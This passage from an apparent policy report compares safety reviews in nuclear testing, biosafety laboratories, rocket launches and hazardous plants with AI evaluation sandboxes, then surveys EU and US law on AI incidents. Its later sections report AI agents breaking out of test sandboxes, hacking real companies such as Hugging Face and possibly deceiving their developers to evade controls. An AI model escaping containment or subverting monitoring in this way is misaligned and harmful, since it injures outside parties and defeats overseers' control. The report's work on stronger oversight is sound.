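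At Level 4, staff work in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. Fans keep the air pressure lower inside than outside, so air flows inwards through any gap. Filters clean the air before it leaves, and the laboratory also has to sterilise its liquid waste.

Before such a laboratory opens, engineers commission it, which means showing that the finished building performs as designed. They measure the air flow, test the filters with fine particles and cut the power to see whether air starts to flow the wrong way. The standard American biosafety manual, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), calls for this verification before work starts and again every year at Levels 3 and 4. Laboratories that hold pathogens on a federal list of the most dangerous must also register with the government and accept inspections.

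Approval of the building does not cover every experiment inside it. Institutions that receive NIH money for genetic engineering must have a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of whom have no other connection with the institution. The committee must approve some experiments before they begin. For others, researchers only have to notify it when they start, and many harmless experiments are exempt. A few, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to treat the infection, also require approval from NIH. The system grew out of a voluntary pause in 1974. Unlike the nuclear testers, the scientists acted before any known accident, stopping certain genetic experiments until they had agreed on precautions.

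The hardest cases are experiments that might make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Reviewers have to choose the containment before anyone knows what the experiment will produce, just as AI testers do with a new model. A US policy issued in May 2024, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, required institutions and funding agencies to review such work in advance. The day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a pause in federally funded research of the most dangerous kind and gave officials 120 days to replace the policy. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement. Researchers can't plan to meet a standard that nobody has written, and AI laboratories could face the same problem if a government required approval before deciding what evidence to accept.

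### The drains at Pirbright

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared in cattle in Surrey, England, a few kilometres from the laboratories at Pirbright. A public research institute and a vaccine manufacturer, Merial, worked with the virus there. The cattle had a strain from the 1960s that survived only in laboratories, so officials immediately suspected the site. The disease reached eight farms before officials stopped it.

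Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated and concluded that the virus had probably escaped through the drains. Waste water from the site could contain live virus until it reached a final treatment plant, and the pipes leading there were old and cracked, with tree roots growing into them. Heavy rain that summer may have helped bring contaminated water to the surface, where building work was going on, and lorries then probably carried contaminated soil out past the first farm.

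The drains offered a way out that bypassed the filters and air locks. They were as much a part of the containment as the rooms where people handled the virus, but they ran underground between two organisations. Those organisations and the government's agriculture department had discussed repairs for years without settling who was responsible. OpenAI's package store was similarly a shared part. A yearly check finds a fault in a shared part only if somebody has put that part on the list of things to check.

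The agriculture department licensed the site and was also a major customer of the institute. After the outbreak, the government gave the job of inspecting such laboratories to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no comparable interest in their work.

### How far the comparison holds

| Regime | What triggers the check | Evidence required | Who judges it | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
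| Underground nuclear tests | Every planned explosion | Geology of the site, depth for the greatest credible yield, plan for sealing the shaft | A panel drawn largely from the testing organisations; the department that runs the tests decides | The Baneberry venting, 1970 |
| Level 3 and 4 laboratories | Opening, then every year | Measured performance of air flow, filters and waste treatment | Engineers working for the laboratory; government inspectors as well for listed pathogens | Infections among laboratory workers |
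| Genetic experiments | The type of experiment | Written plan covering the organism, the change and the precautions | The institution's own committee, with at least two outside members | The scientists' pause of 1974 |

These regimes all rely on the judgement of both insiders who understand the work and people with less to gain from it, but at Pirbright the mix of the two was wrong.

The greatest difference from AI tests is that an AI model can search for a way out, while radioactive gas and pathogens can't. One tester said that radioactive gas will find any possible pathway, but it does so only by following pressure. A model can read error messages and pass on what it finds to later runs. A virus can evolve, but it can't study the building for weaknesses. The panel could therefore expect a site to behave like similar sites in the past, while a sandbox that held 100 earlier models may fail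 with the first one that is able to find its flaw.

Nuclear testers could also estimate the largest possible explosion and choose the burial depth to match. The estimate could be wrong, as Castle Bravo had shown, but the panel could check it. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the most that a new model could do. AI testers therefore have more reason to use barriers that don't depend on the model's ability, such as removing a connection altogether, and the nested vessels are a better example for them than the depth formula.

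The number of AI runs is the other obstacle. The panel reviewed about a dozen nuclear tests a year, and each needed its own hole, which took six to eight weeks to drill. Anthropic's first search alone covered 141,006 runs. Even if one approval covered 1,000 runs, a panel working at the nuclear rate would have needed nearly 12 years. The laboratory model suits large numbers of runs better, because engineers verify the shared building and a committee approves a plan that may cover years of work. For AI, a reviewer could likewise approve a sandbox and a type of evaluation together.

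However, a yearly check would be far too infrequent for software, which changes faster than buildings do. Even the pipes at Pirbright had time to decay.

AI testers can start with a few runs, whereas the nuclear testers had to commit to the whole explosion at once. A reviewer can therefore accept weaker evidence for the first ten runs than the panel needed for a single explosion, provided that any victims could recover from the worst an agent could do in those runs.

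## Rocket launches and the start-up of hazardous plants

The nuclear testers tried to prevent leaks altogether. Rocket companies expect some test flights to explode, and American regulators let them fly if they can show that an explosion is very unlikely to hurt the public. Operators of chemical and nuclear plants face a similar decision at start-up, when they first bring in dangerous materials and a construction fault can begin to do harm.

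### How much risk a launch may impose

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches under Part 450 of the federal aviation regulations. Although it certifies airliners, it does not certify that a rocket works. GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023) reports that FAA officials want a flight that goes wrong to "fail safely".

Under eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, a company may launch only if the expected number of public casualties, meaning deaths and serious injuries, is at most 0.0001 per launch, or one casualty per 10,000 launches. The risk to any one member of the public may not exceed one in a million. For people in aircraft, the company must instead close enough airspace to keep the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft to one in a million or less.

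The expected number of casualties adds up all the ways in which a flight could fail:

E = p₁ × c₁ + p₂ × c₂ + …

Here p is the chance of a particular failure and c is the average number of casualties it would cause. A rocket with a 50% chance of exploding can meet the limit if an explosion would cause no more than 0.0002 casualties on average, because 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001. A rocket that fails once in 100 flights can meet it with an average of up to 0.01 casualties per failure. A company can therefore fly a very unreliable rocket if it chooses a route over empty ocean and keeps people out of the danger area.

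The company works out these figures in a flight safety analysis. It calculates where the rocket would go in normal flight and after each foreseeable malfunction, how the rocket would break up, and where the pieces would land in different winds. It then estimates how many people would be there and how well buildings would protect them. The results determine which areas of land, sea and air the company has to clear.

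A new rocket has no flight record from which to estimate p, so the company has to consider how other new rockets performed on their first flights in similar circumstances. An AI laboratory could likewise start its estimate for a much stronger model from how often sandboxes contained other models when those models were new, rather than from its current sandbox's clean record with weaker ones.

The rules also limit c by itself. If a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 casualties on average, the company needs either a way to end the flight or a reliability record that the FAA accepts, however unlikely the company thinks the failure is. This partly protects against the problem Ord and colleagues described, in which a tiny calculated probability rests on a flawed argument.

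AI testers have no comparable way to estimate c, but Part 450 has a simpler option that suits them better. A company can show that its rocket lacks the energy to travel beyond a cleared area, whatever goes wrong. Testers who remove every outside connection make the same kind of argument.

A limit for AI would also need to cover a whole evaluation. If each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed had carried the risk that the FAA allows for one launch, the expected number of casualties would have been about 14.

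### Ending a flight

Most large rockets carry a flight safety system that can destroy them or shut down their engines. Before launch, the launch company sets limits, such as how far the rocket may stray from its course, and the system must end the flight if the rocket crosses one. It must also end the flight if tracking fails and the rocket might cross a limit undetected. The limits must allow for the delay between a violation and the system's response.

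For the most dangerous flights, the system needs a design reliability of 99.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Showing this by trials alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, by the formula for clean trials. Companies cannot destroy 3,000 rockets in tests, so they combine component tests with analysis of the design.

The FAA requires a launch company to end a flight that can no longer achieve a useful mission if continuing would increase the risk to areas the company does not control. Collecting data about a failure does not count as a useful mission. A similar rule for AI experiments would require researchers to stop a run when an agent leaves its authorised scope and study the records, even if they might learn more by letting it continue.

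The company must also decide in advance who may order a hold, a launch or an abort, and give those people direct access to live safety data. A safety official independently monitors the operation and reports to the mission director, who must address every concern the official raises before giving final approval. Both usually work for the company, so this oversight is usually internal.

### What happens after a failure

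Every licence application includes a mishap plan. The company must notify the FAA immediately if someone dies or suffers a serious injury, and within 24 hours after any other mishap. It must submit a written report within five days. The company must also preserve the evidence, investigate the root causes, and take steps to prevent a repeat before it flies again, unless the FAA agrees otherwise.

Companies can also tell the FAA beforehand that a test may damage or destroy the rocket, and describe the test's objectives, limits and risks. The damage then does not count as a mishap, provided that nobody is seriously hurt, outsiders' property is undamaged and no dangerous debris leaves the cleared area. An AI laboratory could similarly declare that a model may break out of an inner sandbox, so that only an escape from the outer one would count as an incident.

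### Starship's first flight

SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, consists of a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage also called Starship. The FAA licensed its first full test flight on 14 April 2023 after finding that SpaceX met safety, environmental, insurance and other requirements, according to CBS News' *FAA clears the way for maiden flight of SpaceX Starship rocket*. SpaceNews reported that the licence was valid for five years but covered only that launch.

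The rocket lifted off on 20 April. Leaking propellant caused fires at the base of the booster. The fires cut the connection to the main flight computer, and SpaceX lost control of the rocket. The flight safety system sent its destruct command, but an FAA letter quoted by MyRGV describes "an unexpected delay" before the rocket broke up. Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, put the delay at about 40 seconds. The rocket broke up over the Gulf of Mexico four minutes after lift-off, and nobody was hurt.

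The flight termination system was the main protection for the public if the rocket went off course, and the FAA had reviewed it before the launch. The command worked, but the explosives did not destroy the rocket as quickly as expected. A drill in which staff only send a stop command would miss this kind of fault. AI testers therefore need to confirm that the agent's processes have ended and that its logins no longer work.

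The engines also broke the launch pad's foundation, dug a crater and threw concrete over the surrounding area. Musk said afterwards that SpaceX had wrongly expected the concrete to survive one launch, based on an earlier test in which the engines ran at about half thrust. The test was easier than the launch, as a sandbox trial can be when it uses solvable tasks or an older model.

SpaceX led the investigation and the FAA oversaw it. On 8 September, the FAA closed the investigation and required 63 corrective actions (FAA, 2023). SpaceX had to redesign hardware to prevent leaks and fires, strengthen the launch pad, add reviews to its design process, and do more analysis and testing of the flight safety system. Two days later, Musk said that SpaceX had completed the 57 actions needed for the second flight and that the other six were for later flights.

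After the investigation closed, SpaceX still needed a modified licence before it could launch again. The FAA granted it on 15 November after a safety review and an environmental assessment. *FAA to oversee investigation of SpaceX's explosive 2nd Starship flight* (2023) reports that in the launch three days later, all 33 booster engines lit and the two stages separated, but both then exploded. There were no reports of injuries or damage to public property. The FAA required another investigation, which produced 17 more corrective actions, according to Fortune (2024).

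The rules required SpaceX to correct the failures that had affected the public's protection, not to make Starship reliable, and it was still unreliable after the seven months between the flights. Within limits set beforehand, SpaceX could find further faults by flying, the approach Wildavsky favoured.

### What has changed since 2023

In January 2025, Starship exploded on its seventh flight and debris fell over parts of the Caribbean for about 50 minutes, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. Three aircraft carrying about 450 people had to choose between running low on fuel and crossing the closed airspace, and all three landed safely.

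Controllers had prepared extra zones that they could clear if a rocket broke up. Daleo reports that they activated these zones about four minutes after Starship stopped sending data. An airliner flies about 60 kilometres in that time. SpaceX had permission for a flight that might fail, but protecting some aircraft depended on how quickly people responded to a failure.

After another explosion in March, the FAA made SpaceX revise its flight safety analysis. For the next flight, the FAA extended the area closed to aircraft from about 885 to 1,600 nautical miles, according to Via Satellite (2025). ProPublica counted three explosions in Starship's five launches that year, two of which dropped debris over busy air routes. The largest pilots' union questioned whether the FAA had a suitable process for such events. If a safety analysis models the wrong failures, a launch can meet its casualty limit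 on paper and still expose people to more risk than they expected.

Reviews have since become shorter. The FAA took 141 days to close the 2023 investigation. In May 2026, the booster failed on Starship's twelfth flight. Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reported that SpaceX had to investigate before flying again. The FAA closed that case after 52 days, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight* (2026). The two failures were not equally serious, so the difference in review time is weak evidence of how strict the FAA was.

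SpaceX's automatic stops have worked in public view. In July, one halted the thirteenth flight just as the engines began to fire, according to Scientific American's *Unlucky number 13?*. In November, the booster malfunctioned on its way back to the launch tower, and an automatic abort diverted it into the Gulf, where it exploded, according to Hindustan Times' *SpaceX's massive Starship booster explodes in Gulf of Mexico*. The upper stage returned to the tower intact after more than 22 hours in space.

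The rules may loosen. The FAA Aerospace Rulemaking Committee's *Launch and Reentry License Requirements Improvement Aerospace Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2026), from a committee of industry and government members, recommends a narrower definition of a mishap. It also recommends that safety analyses account only for "reasonably likely" sources of uncertainty, rather than all known ones as they must now. The change would save work on familiar rockets, but a company with a new rocket may know of a weakness and misjudge how likely it is to matter, as SpaceX did with its launch pad.

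### How Challenger's warnings became normal

NASA held a series of readiness reviews before each space shuttle flight. Contractors certified their parts, and managers at successively higher levels examined the remaining problems. On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets.

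The Rogers Commission, which investigated for the president, found that engineers had known about damage to these rings since the second shuttle flight in 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In 1985, after gas burned through one ring, NASA imposed a formal restriction on further launches. The manager of the booster project waived the restriction before every later flight, including Challenger's last, and the most senior managers did not know it existed.

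The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected that NASA had treated this damage as reassuring. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a third of its radius. Because tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the erosion were three times as deep, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not meant to erode at all, so erosion showed that something was wrong and could not be a measure of safety. An AI team could make the same mistake by taking comfort from an outer barrier while agents kept getting through the inner one.

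The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA on a conference call that cold might stop the boosters' O-rings from sealing. They recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Several participants later testified that they had felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally the people who wanted to fly had to prove it was safe.

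The engineers also presented their evidence badly. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found that rings had shown heat damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above, but on all four flights at 63 degrees or below. A reviewer of AI tests would likewise need records of runs without incidents, because incident reports alone cannot show which conditions make an incident likely.

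The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people at NASA mostly followed the rules, and each decision looked reasonable given the one before. This makes the problem harder to prevent than rule-breaking. An independent reviewer who attended every meeting for years might have gradually come to accept the same deviations as everyone else.

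### Reviews before a chemical plant starts

The US process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers workplaces with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals. It requires a pre-startup safety review before the chemicals enter a new plant, or one that has changed enough to need new safety information. The review has four parts, each with a fairly close equivalent in AI testing.

| What the plant's review must confirm | Equivalent for an AI evaluation (inference) |
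|---|---|
| Construction and equipment match the design | The sandbox and its network connections match the plan |
| Safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place and adequate | Staff know how to run the test, stop it and notify victims |
| In a new plant, someone has analysed the hazards and the company has dealt with the recommendations. In a modified one, the company has followed its procedure for managing changes | Someone has considered what the agent could reach, and has reviewed any change to the model, tools or network |
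| Every employee who will operate the process has completed training | The people on call have practised with this set-up |

Checking the first item would have revealed the open connection at Irregular. The third is more demanding because it requires the employer to act on the analysis before starting. But the employer carries out the whole review itself and needs no government approval. Inspectors may examine the records later, often only after an accident.

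The rule also leaves a gap, because a plant that restarts after maintenance without a significant change does not need a review. In March 2005, an explosion during such a restart at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found that BP's own policy had required a pre-startup review and that nobody had carried one out. The review would have included a check that nonessential people had left the area. All 15 people who died were in or near temporary office trailers beside the unit.

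### Readiness reviews at nuclear facilities

The US Department of Energy demands more of the contractors that run its nuclear facilities, and its rules are a version of the middle position. Its order on start-up and restart requires a full operational readiness review for the most hazardous cases, such as opening a major new facility or restarting one that the department shut down for safety reasons. Less hazardous cases get a shorter readiness assessment.

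Managers must get the facility ready before a full review, which is meant only to confirm readiness. The contractor's team then examines the facility, the contractor certifies that it is ready, and a separate team from the department examines it again. Reviewers may not assess work they were responsible for.

The teams examine the following matters:

- Management: whether responsibilities for safety are clear, and whether the contractor finds and corrects its own problems.
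- People: whether there are enough qualified staff, and whether interviews, examinations and observation show that they understand the hazards.
- Safety documents: whether they describe the facility as it now is and set limits for operating it.
- Equipment: whether the safety systems work, and whether staff keep testing them.
- Procedures: whether they are correct and staff can follow them.
- Emergencies: whether staff have practised their response in drills.
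- First operations: whether the contractor has a plan for testing the facility step by step as it starts.

Reviewers watch staff operate equipment and respond to simulated emergencies, so a contractor can't pass on paperwork alone. They sort the problems they find into those the contractor must correct before start-up and those that can wait. AI reviewers could do the same. For example, an open network connection would have to be closed before the first run, but a badly written manual for an unused tool could be corrected later.

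### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl disaster began during a safety test on 26 April 1986. Staff at the plant in Soviet Ukraine wanted to know whether a turbine slowing down after losing its steam could power the cooling pumps until emergency generators took over. Earlier tests had not given satisfactory results. The plant's managers regarded the new test as an electrical experiment, so neither the reactor's designers nor the nuclear regulator reviewed its effect on the reactor.

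The test plan required a power level of at least 700 megawatts. A grid controller asked the plant to keep supplying electricity, which delayed the test by about nine hours and left it to a night shift that had had little time to prepare. During the preparations the power fell almost to zero. The operators withdrew most of the control rods, which slow the reaction, but this raised the power to only 200 megawatts. They went ahead with the test. They had also disconnected the emergency cooling and blocked some of the signals that would have shut the reactor down automatically.

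When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods began to descend. They first sped up the reaction in the lower part of the reactor because of a flaw in their design. The reactor exploded within seconds. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within a few months, and radioactive material spread across much of Europe.

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly blamed the operators in its 1986 report, which relied on Soviet accounts. Its revised report of 1992, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to the authorities that had tolerated it. Specialists had seen the shutdown flaw at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected it or made sure that operators understood it. INSAG-7 also concluded that disconnecting the emergency cooling had not affected the outcome, but it strongly criticised the decision to change the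 test on the spot when the reactor's state was very different from the one planned.

Removing a protection does not always cause the accident that follows, so a review limited to the missing protections could have missed the fatal flaw. A reviewer with the right expertise might have asked how the reactor would behave at low power. The plan also needed a rule to end the test if the power left its intended range. AI tests can likewise depart from their plans when a team extends a time limit or repairs a broken task halfway through.

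### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig was preparing to leave a well it had drilled for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Cement at the bottom was supposed to keep oil and gas out. To check the cement, the crew ran a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock. If the cement holds, nothing flows in and the pressure stays at zero after the crew releases it.

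The pressure did not stay at zero. The crew released it several times, and each time it rose again, finally to 1,400 pounds per square inch in the drill pipe. According to the presidential commission that investigated, someone on the rig attributed the pressure to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid higher up pressed on a rubber seal. The commission's experts did not think this effect could explain the reading.

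The crew then repeated the test on a second pipe that led into the same well. Nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes, so they decided the test had succeeded. But the two pipes were connected and should have had the same pressure, so the difference meant that something was wrong with the well or the test. Less than two hours later, gas reached the rig and exploded. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

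No regulation at the time required the test, and neither the government nor the industry had a standard procedure for running or interpreting it. BP did not require the crew to ask engineers on shore about a confusing result. Everyone on the rig had the authority to stop work, but that helped little once the people in charge believed the well was sealed.

American rules now require the test on such wells, and companies must submit their procedure and success criteria beforehand. This makes it harder to invent an explanation for a bad result after seeing it. AI testers could likewise write down beforehand what would count as a failed containment test and who outside the team must agree before anyone dismisses an odd result.

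### When work may resume

The FAA has a useful test for when a company can resume launches after an accident. Since 2020, a company has been able to fly again before the root cause of a mishap is known if the FAA is satisfied that no safety-critical system was responsible and other conditions are met. A rocket's engine may fail on the way to orbit while the systems that protect the public work as intended. By March 2023, the FAA had allowed four returns to flight before the root cause was known, according to GAO.

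In AI testing, this would separate a model failing its task from a barrier or monitor failing. Work could continue after a failed task, but would stop after a barrier or monitor failed until somebody had found the cause. OpenAI's package store was safety-critical in this sense.

The FAA relies heavily on the companies to find the cause. They led all 49 investigations the FAA was responsible for between 2000 and early 2023. FAA officials said that doing the work themselves would take 10 to 20 times as long, because each company knows its own rocket best. But GAO examined 40 reports, written before the FAA's rules required companies to look for root causes, and found that some did not get that far. One gave a structural failure as the cause without explaining why the structure had failed. By September 2025, the FAA had evaluated its process and made improvements but still had no criteria for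 deciding when a company should investigate itself, according to GAO.

A long pause in launches does not guarantee lasting change either. After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint, created a new safety office and waited 32 months before flying the shuttle again. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. The investigating board found that many of the organisational causes of the Challenger accident had returned.

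### Whether the reviews reduce accidents

No study seems to have measured how many accidents launch licensing, pre-startup reviews or nuclear readiness reviews prevent. The launch record is good. GAO counted 50 mishaps in 433 flights from 2000 to early 2023, which killed one crew member but caused no deaths, serious injuries or significant property damage among the public. But 433 flights without public harm are only enough to establish, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of such harm is below about 0.7 per cent per flight. Even if each harmful accident hurt only one person, that upper bound would be about 70 times the FAA's casualty limit.

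Major accidents are so rare that it is hard to compare accident rates with and without a review. If a type of plant had one major accident every 1,000 years of operation and a review halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 years of operation with the review, and as many without it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

Evidence from related checks is mixed. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson found in 2012 that injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at Californian workplaces chosen at random for safety inspections, compared with similar workplaces that were not chosen. These inspections covered ordinary work, and the injuries were mostly everyday ones. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after surgical teams at eight hospitals began using a short checklist before, during and after operations.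 But David Urbach and colleagues found no significant reduction in deaths or complications when hospitals across Ontario adopted such checklists. One possible reason is that some staff completed the form without making the checks.

AI laboratories could get an answer sooner than the owners of chemical plants. They could extend Raftari's idea of testing reviewers with planted proposals by also planting faults in sandboxes. A laboratory would make a set of copies of a sandbox, plant a known fault in half of them, and count how many faults the reviewers find and how many sound copies they reject. The test would not show how well reviewers find kinds of fault that nobody had thought to plant.

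## Who signs off, what the law requires and what delay costs

Rocket companies and the contractors that run American nuclear facilities know who has to approve their work and what evidence that person will want. As of December 2026, neither European Union nor American law requires anyone outside an AI laboratory to accept evidence of containment before a high-risk test starts. Existing laws mostly require developers to produce a general plan for managing risk and to report serious incidents.

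According to Tam's *United States*, some of the American state laws have passed but do not apply yet, and Congress has not passed any of the federal bills.

| Law or agreement | Status in December 2026 | Before a test | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible for developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, but lawyers dispute whether this covers tests of unreleased models | Report serious incidents, with the same dispute |
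| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and manage catastrophic risk from internal use | Report "critical safety incidents" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed; takes effect in January 2027 | Will require a safety framework | Same definition of an incident as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed; yearly outside audits start in 2028 | Publish a safety framework; the audits check compliance each year, not each test | Same definition again |
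| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary; signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, with an outside evaluator to assess them | Companies should fix the problems they find |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Nothing unless it passes | Nothing unless it passes |

### Whether European law covers a test

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the models and their infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta did not.

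The code comes fairly close to requiring a check before a test. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that companies that sign it must assess risks throughout a model's life and continue developing the model only if those risks are acceptable, but the companies make that judgement themselves. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to assess the model, but it doesn't require them to approve the sandbox first.

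The dispute is about Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Anselm Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because the evaluation was internal and the reporting duty applies to models already on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* makes the same point about the research model that did most of the damage, which OpenAI never released. Küsters thinks the gap is built into the law, because the most demanding tests of dangerous abilities happen before release. Aviation accident investigators, by contrast, cover test flights as well as certified aircraft.

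The Commission reads the law differently. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exemption also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A developer that deliberately gave its agents open internet access might therefore find it harder to claim the exemption, though it is unclear what counts as real-world conditions.

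Pistillo's reading suggests that testing before internal use is arguably exempt, while internal use itself is arguably covered unless the company developed and uses the model only for scientific research. If the company later sells the model, the Commission could also argue that the legal duties applied throughout its development, including testing. That argument is weaker for a prototype that never leaves the laboratory, so the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face may be the kind the law covers least.

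If the Commission's view prevails, the Act will mainly govern what happens after a breach. Nobody will have to show that a sandbox is sound before using it, but a developer whose agent escapes may have to explain why it thought the sandbox was. Laboratories would therefore still have a good reason to record their evidence beforehand.

### The European inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers in late August, about three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. Providers of the most advanced models got extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The requests came after the summer's breaches.

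In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there were and which took place in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both as early as that month, although the decision could be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. Its spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

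Both companies had told the Commission about their July disclosures before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in November that the reports did not give her office an overall picture. Her office had learned of some cases from the press, and she said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

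The code gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* found it unclear which duty OpenAI's report fell under, since the agents stole nothing and nobody had shown measurable harm.

### When nobody has to report a breach

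The American state laws define an incident more narrowly. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded in July that OpenAI had arguably not been legally obliged to disclose the Hugging Face breach. The paper examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which all define a critical safety incident in the same words.

The definition has four categories. Three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury up to more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach did nothing of the kind. The fourth category requires no injury, but an incident has to meet three conditions at once:

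- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
- The way it did so demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the first condition was arguable. The models had bypassed restrictions, but they may just have used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide this. The second condition was also arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking within a sandbox and had not expected an attack on a real company. The third was the hardest to satisfy, because the financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt.

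Anthropic's breaches at Irregular fit the definition even less well. The agents went out through a connection that was already open, so there was no control for them to subvert. These laws may therefore not require anyone to report an agent that breaks into a real company because of a setup error, though the company it attacked might well want the government to know.

The law also makes reporting depend on facts that often become clear only after an investigation, such as whether a model was deceptive or whether an event points to a higher risk of catastrophe. But the purpose of a report is to start that investigation. Ortega's proposal avoids this problem because a developer would only have to notice that one of its written claims was no longer true. Even when a report is compulsory, the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

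Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or expose a safety failure, whether or not anybody was harmed. They would extend the rules to unreleased models and give agencies the power to investigate. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice during the emergency and the details later. They also warn that a company has a reason to assess less if its duty to report depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for one. A company would likewise have a reason to check a sandbox less if the duty depended on those checks and the law set no minimum standard for them.

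State officials have meanwhile used their general powers. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and 15 states told the company to preserve its documents, according to the Next Web article on OpenAI's missed signals. These actions and the lawsuits by California and Florida can uncover facts, but they all came after the breach.

### What may change in American law

California lets developers design their own precautions and checks their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for fixed rules. They accept that the state will need a stronger assessment system and more information about serious incidents.

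In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California officials to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state published them on 18 November. They include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*), but they are proposals for new legislation and are not yet binding.

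The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Six AI companies signed the White House Accord in September, but it creates no new legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord does address the summer's breaches. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says that companies are to ensure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. Each company also works with an outside auditor or evaluator and sets up an independent board committee to oversee the controls. But the government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe a method, and the companies meet to agree on standards among themselves. An executive order that President Trump signed the same day mostly tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows.

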